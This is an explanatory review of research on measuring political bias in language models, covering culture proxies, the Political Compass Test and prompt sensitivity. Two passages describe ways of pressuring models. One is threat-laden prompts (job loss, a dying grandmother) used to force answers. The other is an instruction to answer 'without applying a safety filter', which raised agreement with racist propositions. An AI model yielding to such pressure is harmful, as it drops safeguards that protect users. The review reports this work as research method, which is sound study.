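# Measuring Political Bias in Language Models as a Proxy for Culture

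## How political questions came to stand for culture

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People all over the world now use these programs, and researchers have begun to ask whether a given model suits one culture better than another. For instance, they ask whether it handles Indonesian customs as well as American ones, or whether its answers about family, religion and government are closer to American views than to Indonesian views. Some of the evidence comes from political questions. A researcher gives a model statements about taxes, immigration or abortion, turns its answers into a score, and compares that score with a political scale or with the answers of some group of people. If the model's answers consistently lean in one direction, the result is usually called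 political bias.

Phrases such as "the model agrees" are shorthand in this literature. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared model answers with American opinion polls, but they write that they do not treat models as having opinions of their own. They attribute the opinions to the internet users who wrote the training text, the paid workers who rated the model's answers, and the model's designers.

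### Where a political tendency could come from

Those people influence the model at different stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Developers then use instruction tuning to make it respond as an assistant would, training it on example dialogues and often on pairs of answers in which raters have marked the better one. A political tendency could enter at either stage, if the web text, the example answers or the raters lean one way.

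In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three openly documented model families and used two other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents made up about 5.4% of the pre-training text and 2.5% of the later material. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The ratio was 1.66 to 1 at its lowest and about 6.3 to 1 in the instruction-tuning dialogues. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifying models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

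Ceron and colleagues then took eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, and compared the direction of the documents with the direction of the models' answers. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most of the base models already showed the pattern before instruction tuning. But each correlation is based on only eight points, and the margins are wide. For the Falcon model the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and for the Pythia model the result was not statistically significant. A correlation also doesn't show that the text caused the answers. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They trained two finished models further on partisan news and Reddit posts, then tested them again. Left-leaning text generally moved a model's score to the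 left and right-leaning text moved it to the right, but most of the shifts were small, and both models were small by present standards.

The evidence on instruction tuning points the same way, but less consistently. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested eleven models and found that the instruction-tuned ones were generally further left than the base models. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, while a tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models. The tendency probably depends on how each company tunes its models and whom it hires to rate the answers.

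### Culture by proxy

The link between political questions and culture comes from a survey of the research, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024). Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, along with Google Scholar and the proceedings of two other conferences. They searched for "culture" and "cultural", but also for much broader words such as "norms", "values", "moral" and "social". After sifting the results by hand, they had 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. They intended to label each paper by how it defined culture, how it questioned the model, and which languages and cultures it covered.

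None of the 90 papers in the survey explicitly defined culture. The survey team had not expected this, according to MBZUAI's *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024), an article from the university where several of them work. They looked instead at the data each paper used. A researcher who tests a model on recipes has in practice chosen food as the part of culture to measure, whether or not they define culture. Food is then a proxy for culture, a measurable feature that stands in for something too diffuse to measure directly.

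Adilazuarda and colleagues found twelve kinds of proxy and divided them into two groups. A demographic proxy is an attribute that identifies the people whose culture is being studied. The survey lists seven: region, language, ethnicity, race, religion, gender and education. A semantic proxy is the subject on which the researcher compares those people. For these, the survey borrows a list of 21 "semantic domains" from Thompson and colleagues (2020), which are areas of vocabulary, such as kinship, food and drink, or the house, where culture strongly shapes how people use words. The survey's chart includes only the four domains that had attracted enough work, plus a fifth heading, names of people and places, that was not on the borrowed list. Both kinds of proxy apply to the same study. If a researcher tests what a model knows about a country's festivals, the country is the demographic proxy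 and festivals are the semantic one.

The 90 papers favoured a few proxies. Region served as a proxy in 37 of them, language in 35, and both together in 17. Adilazuarda and colleagues do not state whether the first two figures include the 17, so between 55 and 89 papers used at least one of the two. Of the 55 papers on semantic domains, 25 dealt with emotions and values, while none studied kinship, time or quantity.

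According to the survey, researchers focus on values partly because of the current interest in AI ethics and partly because it is convenient. Instruments for measuring values already existed, above all the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire on beliefs that academic teams put to people in some 120 countries every few years. It gives researchers free questions, answer options and human answers for comparison. Political questions are convenient for the same reason. Santurkar and colleagues chose opinion polls because experts had already picked the topics and tested the wording, thousands of people had answered, and the multiple-choice format is easy to put in a prompt. Nobody has collected comparable data on, for example, how people in fifty countries use kinship terms to be polite.

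Researchers still normally use proxies to study culture. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that researchers approximate culture through countries, languages, values surveys, food or rituals. Another survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), treats such proxies as modelling choices for a particular purpose and recommends that researchers justify their choice.

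### Politics as the subject and politics as the group

Thompson and colleagues' survey places political questionnaires in a domain called "social and political relations". The sixteen papers listed there cover quite different subjects. They include a collection of everyday social norms, a paper on the word game Codenames, and two Korean datasets on social bias. The domain also includes work by Feng and colleagues, who gave models the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis), and by Santurkar and colleagues, whose OpinionQA dataset consists of American poll questions.

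Here politics is the subject of the questions, but it can also define the group with which a model is compared. Santurkar and colleagues use it both ways. They ask a model about abortion or guns, then check whether its answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The comparison uses party as a demographic proxy, like country or religion. Party is not among the survey's seven demographic proxies, although Adilazuarda and colleagues do mention political affiliation as one of the things that define the several cultures each person belongs to.

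The two roles lead to different claims. If a model's answers on immigration differ from those of most Indonesians, the finding is about a country, with politics as the subject. If the answers are closer to those of Democrats than Republicans, the finding is about a division within one country. Whether that division is between cultures depends on a definition that the researcher may never have given. The choice of role can even decide whether a text counts as cultural. *ExCAM* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural awareness, counts a text as culture-related if a reader can infer which group or population it concerns, a test based on the survey's demographic proxies. By that rule, a statement that taxes are too high would not qualify unless it indicated a group, such as Indonesian taxpayers.

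Most political-bias studies do not claim to measure culture. Feng and colleagues describe their aim as measuring political leanings and the fairness of software built on models that have them. Santurkar and colleagues set out to measure the opinions of American demographic groups, and they limit their conclusions to the United States. Neither paper defines culture, since neither set out to study it. The survey classed both as studies of culture, and probably found them because its search terms were broad. The classification is still reasonable, since attitudes to authority, religion or the family differ between societies and the questionnaires cover them. But others, rather than the researchers themselves, have inferred from a model's left-leaning answers that it fits one culture better than another.

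One paper under the same heading, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), does make the cultural claim. Johnson, Panai and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, texts that carry the values of several countries and looked for places where the output altered those values. They then used World Values Survey data to judge whether the altered version was closer to dominant American opinion. They study values, treat the nation as the group that holds them, and argue openly for the connection between the two. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and in their view language carries the values of the people who write it.

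### Three meanings of political bias

Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and write "stance" instead, because they think readers tend to take "bias" to mean a fault that needs correcting. Faulborn and colleagues complain that "bias" has no general definition. Researchers use the term for at least three different things, and a model can have one without the others.

The most common meaning is distance from a supposed neutral point. The measure that Faulborn and colleagues propose shows how such a point comes about. They sort political statements into left and right. For the left-wing statements they take the share with which the model agrees and subtract the share with which it disagrees; they do the same for the right-wing statements, and then compute

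bias = (right score − left score) / 2

The result runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). If a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its score on them is 0.5. If it also agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its score on those is −0.2, and its bias is (−0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.35.

Models that behave quite differently can all score zero on this scale, even though zero looks like neutrality. A model scores zero if it answers every statement neutrally, but also if it agrees with everything. Faulborn and colleagues accept this, since they regard a model that argues for both sides as having no consistent ideology. A model with strong left-wing answers on some topics and equally strong right-wing answers on others also scores zero, which seems to be common. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim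 and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and concluded that the models' apparent moderation came largely from partisan positions cancelling out.

A deeper objection is that the neutral point may not exist. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that nothing can fully meet this definition, because moderation between left and right is also a political position, and declining to take a position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Fisher and colleagues still think that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should try to approximate it. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude, more radically, that if neutrality has no clear definition, neither does deviation from it. They point out that political scientists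 avoid the term "political bias" and instead describe the pattern of positions that somebody expresses.

Bias can also mean closeness to one group's opinions. Measuring it requires a reference population, meaning the people, parties or countries whose answers serve for comparison, but no neutral point. Santurkar and colleagues compare each model with 60 American groups, and since those groups disagree with one another, no model could match them all. The result always depends on which groups are chosen. If 60% of a country's adults favour a higher minimum wage, a model that favours it 60% of the time matches the population perfectly on that question, but its answers lean left on a left–right scale, and a developer who corrected the lean would make the match worse.

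The remaining meaning of political bias is unequal treatment of two sides. It concerns how a model handles people, parties or sources, whatever position its answers to a questionnaire might suggest. A chatbot is biased in this sense if it refuses to write a joke about one party's leader but writes one about the other's. Feng and colleagues tested for something similar by building detectors of hate speech and misinformation on top of models with different political leanings. They found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but that the detectors differed in how they treated particular identity groups and partisan news sources. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) presents a benchmark, built on votes in three parliaments, that scores a model's ideological position separately from its bias towards named parties.

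Questionnaires are easy to run, but a model's position on one may not predict unequal treatment. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that instructing a model to take on a political role changed its performance on later tasks. The changes varied with the task and the dataset, and the role's political position did not simply determine them.

### Choosing from a list and answering freely

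Nearly all studies of culture in language models work by sending the model prompts and reading its responses. Adilazuarda and colleagues illustrate the usual form with a prompt from Cao and colleagues (2023). It begins with an instruction to pick one option, followed by a question that starts "Do people in [COUNTRY_NAME] believe" and is about how justifiable it is to claim government benefits without being entitled to them. The options are never justifiable, always justifiable, and something in between.

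That prompt contains both kinds of proxy. The country that fills the blank is the demographic proxy, and the question from the World Values Survey, which is as political as it is cultural, is the semantic one. Researchers can use the prompt for two different tests. They can fill in one country after another and compare each answer with what people there told the survey, which tests how well the model can describe them. Or they can leave the country out and see whose answers the model's default reply resembles. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that a default reply resembling American answers shows a bias in the default, but does not prove that the model would fail if asked about Indonesia.

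A forced-choice prompt tells the model to pick an answer from a list, while an open-ended prompt asks the same question and lets the model reply in its own words. Forced-choice answers are trivial to score and can be compared directly with those of survey respondents, who chose from the same list. Free text has to be read by a person or sorted by another program, which can be difficult. When Faulborn and colleagues collected free-text answers, the off-the-shelf program they tried first performed poorly. They trained a better one but still discarded about a third of the answers because its classifications of them were too uncertain.

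Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, since hardly anyone orders one to reply with a single letter. Forced choice can also suppress a model's tendency to avoid taking sides. Developers train many models to do this on contentious issues, yet Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 or 2% when the model had a list of answers to choose from. They leave open whether a lean that appears in multiple choice would also appear in conversation. Bagheri Nezhad cites work in which open-ended tests of cultural knowledge led to different conclusions from closed ones, because a free answer can express doubt or partial knowledge that the listed options don't cover.

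Chatterjee measured how much the format affects political scores. He gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other details that ought to make no difference. Most of the models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average. But the phrasing of the instruction, the language and the answer format each significantly affected a model's score, so a single run reflects both the model's tendency and the choices of whoever wrote the prompt.

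## The Political Compass Test

Many studies that measure a language model's political position use the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which uses the quiz, credits it to Pace News Ltd and dates it to 2001. The quiz has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" or "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral or "don't know" option.

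The propositions come under six headings. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count 7 on country and world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Much of the test therefore has little to do with government policy. Some propositions concern spanking, abstract art, astrology, and whether a mother's first duty is to the home, so a researcher could treat it as a test of cultural values as easily as one of politics. The website offers translations, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used official versions in 14 languages, from Bulgarian to Turkish.

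### From answers to coordinates

A completed test produces two scores, each between −10 and 10. The economic axis runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). Every answer is worth a certain number of points, and each score is the sum of the points for its axis.

The example below shows the arithmetic with four real propositions and made-up weights. Strongly disagree counts as −2, disagree as −1, agree as 1 and strongly agree as 2.

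| Proposition | Axis | Invented weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich are too highly taxed | Economic | 1 | Disagree (−1) | −1 |
| Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold | Economic | −0.5 | Strongly agree (2) | −1 |
| All authority should be questioned | Social | −0.5 | Agree (1) | −0.5 |
| Good parents sometimes have to spank their children | Social | 0.5 | Strongly disagree (−2) | −1 |

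The economic score is −2 and the social score is −1.5, which puts this respondent in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. If a small change in the question turned the first answer from disagree to agree, the economic score would rise from −2 to 0. A model must agree or disagree even when it is almost evenly split on a proposition, so a small change in the question can visibly shift the total.

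The test's publishers keep its weights secret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues) reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. On 50 sets held back for checking, the formula was typically off by about 0.003 points. By this reconstruction, 18 propositions affect only the economic score and 43 only the social score. The remaining one, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. An earlier reconstruction found 17 economic and 45 social propositions.

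The economic score depends on fewer propositions than the social score, so each one affects it more. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points, or the social score by 0.47. Scores from random answers therefore vary more on the economic axis.

The social propositions are less evenly balanced than the economic ones. Agreement is the left-wing answer to nine economic propositions and the right-wing answer to the other nine. On the social axis, agreement moves the score in one direction for 31 propositions and in the other for only 12. A program that strongly disagreed with every proposition without reading it would score zero on the economic axis but about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. Some of a model's social score may therefore come from a general tendency to agree or disagree.

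A score near the centre is also hard to interpret, since random answers average out to zero on both axes. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, stayed close to the centre whatever role they told it to play. Its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as random guesses would. The largest Gemma model's answers did so about 70% of the time on both axes.

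### Early models and partisan text

Some of the 14 models that Feng and colleagues tested in 2023, including BERT and RoBERTa, could not answer questions because they were trained to fill in missing words. For these models, the team followed each proposition with the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten words that the model rated most probable for the gap. They added up the probabilities of the words that expressed agreement, such as "support" and "endorse", and did the same for words that expressed disagreement, such as "oppose". If the total for agreement was higher by more than 0.3, they recorded strong agreement, and if it was higher by less, they recorded agreement. They treated disagreement in the same way.

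The team asked models that write text, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to respond to each proposition. They collected ten replies to each one and ran them through a stance detector, a separate program that judges whether a text agrees with a statement. They dropped the replies on which the detector was unsure and averaged the rest. When people checked a sample of 110 replies, the detector was right on 97% of those that took a clear stance. Replies without a clear stance are harder to judge, and Faulborn and colleagues had to replace this detector.

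The models fell in all four quadrants of the chart. BERT and its relatives were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models, and Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the older models learned more from books and the newer ones more from the web. The models were much further from the centre on the social axis (2.97 points on average) than on the economic one (0.87). The team attributes this to people on social media arguing more about social issues than about economics. Another possible explanation is the test's lopsided scoring. If some of these early models tended to agree with almost anything, they would have moved along the social axis and stayed near zero on the economic one.

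For the next experiment, the team gathered six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three kinds of Reddit posts. They sorted the news using ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning, and filtered out posts that looked hateful. Then they trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each collection and repeated the test.

Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (clearly authoritarian) to −3.03 (clearly libertarian). On average, Reddit posts changed the score by only 1.60 points and news articles by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model towards the ends of the scale.

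In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on eight datasets, some political and some not, and ran about 3,000 tests. Fine-tuning changed the scores, but political text shifted them no differently from neutral text. A change in score after training on partisan text is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the model absorbed the text's politics. Feng and colleagues have stronger evidence, since the direction of the shift generally matched the direction of the text.

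The hate speech and misinformation detectors used the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions. On misinformation, the original reached 88.8% accuracy (averaged over true and false items), and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts reached 86.0%. On one of the two hate-speech datasets, the same two models differed by only 0.4 points.

The differences were clearer for particular groups. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9. Left-leaning versions were generally better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning versions at detecting it against dominant groups. Among the exceptions, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against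 men. On misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with CNN and the New York Times, while right-leaning versions did the opposite. Most of the gaps in hate-speech detection are only a few points, so the experiment shows that political training text can affect such tools, but not that the effect is large.

### Forcing an answer

When chatbots arrived, researchers could give them the test as written, with the four answers listed, but many chatbots declined to choose. Röttger and colleagues searched for papers that had used the test on language models and had found twelve by February 2024. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chatbot model at the time. Only three checked whether changing the prompt or the order of the propositions affected the result.

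Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models themselves. They first listed the four possible answers without requiring the models to choose one. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four OpenAI models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one across the 62 propositions. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the team read, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. Arguing both sides of a contested question is reasonable, but the test cannot score it.

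The researchers then used four prompts that applied increasing pressure. The first told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would otherwise die. Mistral gave a valid answer every time under all four prompts, and GPT-3.5 did so at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompts included threats. GPT-4 rarely gave a valid answer. The researchers object to earlier work on these grounds. If a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is weak evidence of how the model behaves by default.

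Röttger and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by writing ten paraphrases of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". They used the two models that gave the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and set them to always return their most probable answer so that chance could not affect the result. GPT-3.5's position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) when it was asked how it "perceives" the propositions to (−3.2, −4.4) when it was asked to "state" its opinion. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) with a similar change. Both moved about three points across the chart, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election.

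Changing the wording of the prompt also flipped individual answers between agreement and disagreement. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers flipped in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's on 14. Although their exact positions depended heavily on the prompt, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording.

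In the last experiment, the models wrote free text. The prompts set up a situation, such as starting a personal blog or speaking on a podcast, and asked for a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-4 classified the replies as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched human judgements on at least 99% of a checked sample. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. Roughly two thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved to the right, and most changes on social propositions moved towards the libertarian side.

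This apparent ideological shift may largely reflect how readily the model agrees with propositions. Many of the social propositions state the stricter position, for instance that the death penalty should be an option or that children must learn to accept discipline, so a model that disagrees more readily will score as more libertarian. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (Wright, Arora et al., 2024) found something similar in Llama 3, which tended to agree with propositions when it had to pick an option and to disagree more when it wrote freely.

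Wright and colleagues collected 156,240 responses from six models, using 20 versions of the instructions and 21 descriptions of the person the model should answer as. As expected, telling a model to answer as somebody on the far left or far right changed its score a lot. Gender and social class also had significant effects in most models. But telling a model to answer as a person from the United States, Denmark, South Korea, Brazil or India made no significant difference on either axis. People in those countries differ in their views on religion, family and the state, so either the models failed to represent the differences or combining the answers into two scores hid them. In both cases, we can learn little about national culture from the test score.

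Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models in situations that resemble real use, check how much the results depend on the prompt, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. The later IssueBench dataset follows the first recommendation because it is built from realistic writing requests.

### Stable scores in newer models

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how serious prompt sensitivity is, meaning the change in a model's answers caused by wording or format that should not matter. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each with the same prompt. The average position of 25 models was in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was on the left but very slightly authoritarian.

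Sakhawat and colleagues then gave seven models the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues and measured how much different factors contributed to the variation in scores. The choice of model accounted for 96.9% of the variance on the economic axis and 94.8% on the social axis, while wording accounted for less than 1% on each. They conclude that the scores are largely stable, but acknowledge that how the test is run still partly affects them.

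Debevc and colleagues tried 300 prompt combinations on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and they consider a single run of the test unreliable.

Much of the disagreement disappears because a share of variance measures the effect of wording relative to the distance between the models in the sample. The seven models' average economic scores ranged widely, from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the only one on the economic right. If rewording had shifted each model's score with a standard deviation of one full point, several times what Sakhawat and colleagues observed, model identity would still have accounted for nearly 90% of the variance. A high share therefore means that we can distinguish Grok from Gemini whatever the wording, but not that either score is precise.

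The share for wording also includes only effects that the models have in common. If a phrase moves one model to the left and another to the right, the effects cancel in that share and are counted in the unexplained remainder instead. On the economic axis, the remainder is about 2.6%, roughly five times the share for wording. Each model completed the test only once per wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remainder is due to chance.

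Even so, the shifts were smaller than those in the 2024 study. On the two compass axes, the standard deviation across the ten wordings was between 0.1 and 0.4 points for every model, so the two most distant results for any model were less than two points apart on either axis. Newer and larger models are probably steadier. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* similarly found that smaller models sometimes changed their votes after a rewording and larger ones rarely did. But it also lists GPT-3.5 among the stable models, so size or age can't be the whole explanation.

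The prompts differed as well. Sakhawat and colleagues changed one line in a long, fixed set of instructions that presented the task as a standardised survey and specified the exact form of the reply. Röttger and colleagues used a much shorter prompt, and the opening question made up a large part of it. Debevc and colleagues changed many things at once, including the language. These changes are unlikely to produce the same amount of movement.

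The way researchers select a model's answer may also matter. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, a tiny shift can reverse the most probable answer while barely changing the probabilities. Röttger and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer. Debevc and colleagues computed scores from the full probabilities, and found that settings which force the most probable answer make a model look more certain but also make it more sensitive to the prompt. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. Kamal and colleagues found that such settings hardly affect the scores directly. The two results are compatible, because the settings could change how much the prompt matters without changing the average score.

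Some prompt changes had far larger effects than anything in the paraphrase experiments. In one prompt, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a reply before choosing an answer, this instruction made their social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian, depending on the model. This was partly because they became more likely to agree with any statement, including the propositions on racial superiority and astrology. The result shows how far a score can move without any change to the model, though few people would call the instruction a harmless paraphrase.

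The language effect is the most relevant to culture, because a model that scores further left in one language than in another may have picked up the views of the people who speak it. Debevc and colleagues think that translation and the models' uneven language skills are more likely causes than local political culture. Changing the language shifted their results a little but rarely changed their order. For example, a model playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to that part of the chart in all 14 languages. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German. However, the study can't separate the effect of culture from that of language, because the team never varied the country independently of the language.

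The uncertainty in such comparisons is also large. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average scores on 62 statements in many languages, on a scale where zero is neutral. Portuguese averaged −2.49 and Northern Sotho 1.22, which is a real difference. But the plausible range for Spanish ran from −0.97 to 0.86, and German, French, Hindi and Japanese were also indistinguishable from neutral. With only 62 statements, the middle of a ranking of languages by political leaning would be mostly noise.

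### What the social axis measures

A test can give stable scores without measuring what it is named for. Sakhawat and colleagues checked for this problem, a lack of construct validity, by giving their models two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, to see whether scales with similar names gave similar results.

Models that were further left on the Political Compass's economic axis were also further left on the other two tests, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. The compass's social axis is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it mostly failed to match the SapplyValues scale for attitudes to authority, with a correlation of only 0.03. It correlated substantially with a separate SapplyValues scale for cultural progressivism, which covers whether one favours traditional or changing social norms. For example, GPT-4.1 scored −5.4 on the compass's social axis,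 which is firmly libertarian, but 2.1 on the authority scale, which is slightly authoritarian.

The size of the link with progressivism is less clear, because the paper gives it as both 0.719 and −0.643. Sakhawat and colleagues say the second figure is the same correlation, calculated before they reversed one of the scales so that both pointed the same way. That can't be right, because reversing a scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size.

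The two figures seem to come from different data. The paper's appendix presents −0.643 as a correlation between the average scores of different models, and the averages printed for the 26 models give a similar figure, about −0.66. The significance level reported with 0.719 would be far too strong for 26 data points, but it fits 70, the number of results from seven models with ten wordings each. These 70 results are not independent, since each model appears ten times, so −0.643 is the safer figure. It implies that differences in progressivism account for about 40% of the variation in the social score.

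The result is believable given the test's propositions. Comparatively few of the social ones are about the power of the state, and many are about sex, religion, child-rearing and race. A model reported as "libertarian" may therefore be doing little more than rejecting traditional views on these subjects. This is in some ways helpful to researchers studying culture, since attitudes to family and religion are closer to what they want to measure than attitudes to government power are.

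SapplyValues is another internet quiz, though, and its authority scale was the least stable of those tested. Model identity accounted for only 73% of that scale's variance in the rewording experiment, compared with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Noise in the scale could explain part of the missing correlation. The link with progressivism also fails when we follow a single model through training. After instruction tuning, Meta's Llama 3 70B was 5.9 points more progressive on SapplyValues but 1.6 points less libertarian on the compass.

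Sakhawat and colleagues also looked for a connection between test scores and behaviour. They had the 26 models rate the political leaning of 1,063 news articles and compared the ratings with published labels for the outlets. On average, the models rated articles slightly too far to the left, and they were much worse at recognising far-right articles (2% correct) than far-left ones (19%). But a model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors. Feng and colleagues did find such a connection, but they had deliberately trained versions of one model in opposite directions. The 26 commercial and open models were mostly in the same quarter of the chart, and the sample was too small to detect anything but a strong relationship. The result closest to significance was a link between progressivism and the gap in errors between far-right and far-left articles. Chance alone would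 produce a link at least that strong 6.6% of the time.

### A replacement questionnaire

Few researchers who use the Political Compass Test defend it as an instrument. Feng and colleagues criticise its unclear scoring, vague statements, suspected libertarian bias, and focus on Western debates. Debevc and colleagues add that the propositions have apparently changed little since 2001, and that the centre of the chart does not necessarily represent the average opinion of any real population. Röttger and colleagues reply, in effect, that the alternatives can be worse. One alternative, used in several studies, is a "political coordinates test" from a website that also offers a quiz on pet and drink preferences.

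*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reasons for continuing to use the Political Compass Test: its fixed format makes it easy to compare many models, and earlier work found that models lean in the same direction on other questionnaires. These are fair reasons for using the test to compare models, but weaker reasons for believing that its axes measure what they are named after.

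Faulborn and colleagues object that the compass's publishers have disclosed little about how they wrote and tested the propositions, that some are irrelevant (such as the one on astrology), and that others are loaded. Their replacement uses the items on political leaning from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which survey researchers have developed and documented over decades. To compare the two, they took a total of 89 statements from both sources. Two members of the team labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural, with good but imperfect agreement.

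GPT-4 then rewrote every statement twice, once with the same meaning and once with the opposite political view. The opposite version corrects for agreeableness, since agreeing with both sides cancels out in the score. Combining the three versions of each statement with ten openings, which ranged from a bare statement to "I would be really happy if you would give me your opinion", gave 30 prompts per statement. All but one of the openings let the model answer freely. Running each prompt three times on 11 models produced 88,110 responses.

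No model was clearly on the right. The base models were close to zero on average, but their results depended heavily on the prompt's opening. The smallest Llama 2 base model came out moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". The instruction-tuned models were steadier, apart from GPT-3.5. The opening that demanded a rating from 1 to 5 shifted results much more than the others, in no consistent direction, so forced choice did not simply recover a model's average free answer.

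The Political Compass Test made some models look more biased than the survey items did. GPT-3.5 appeared further left overall, and both Mistral models appeared further left on cultural issues. Two of GPT-3.5's answers suggest how such differences arise. It agreed with the compass statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect support from society, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Many people would agree with both, because the statements concern the same policy area but bring different considerations to mind. A questionnaire's score therefore depends on how many statements of each kind it includes.

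The models' rankings on the two questionnaires were still broadly similar. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.71 for economic issues and 0.6 for cultural ones. With 11 models there are 55 possible pairs, and a tau of 0.6 means that about 44 of them were in the same order on both questionnaires. So Faulborn and colleagues don't dismiss the earlier research. If one model is well to the left of another on one questionnaire, it will often be to the left on another, though how far left it appears may change.

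The questionnaire used by Faulborn and colleagues also has weaknesses. Survey researchers tested the original items on people, which doesn't guarantee that the items work on a language model, especially after GPT-4 has rewritten them. Each item's label as left or right also depends on two annotators, and "left" does not mean the same thing in every country that the World Values Survey covers. Like many political scientists, Faulborn and colleagues use "cultural" for the non-economic side of politics. A left-wing score on that dimension means that a model gives liberal answers on social issues. The score alone can't show which society's people the model resembles, because the team used the survey's questions without comparing the models with the people who had answered them.

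## OpinionQA and American opinion polls

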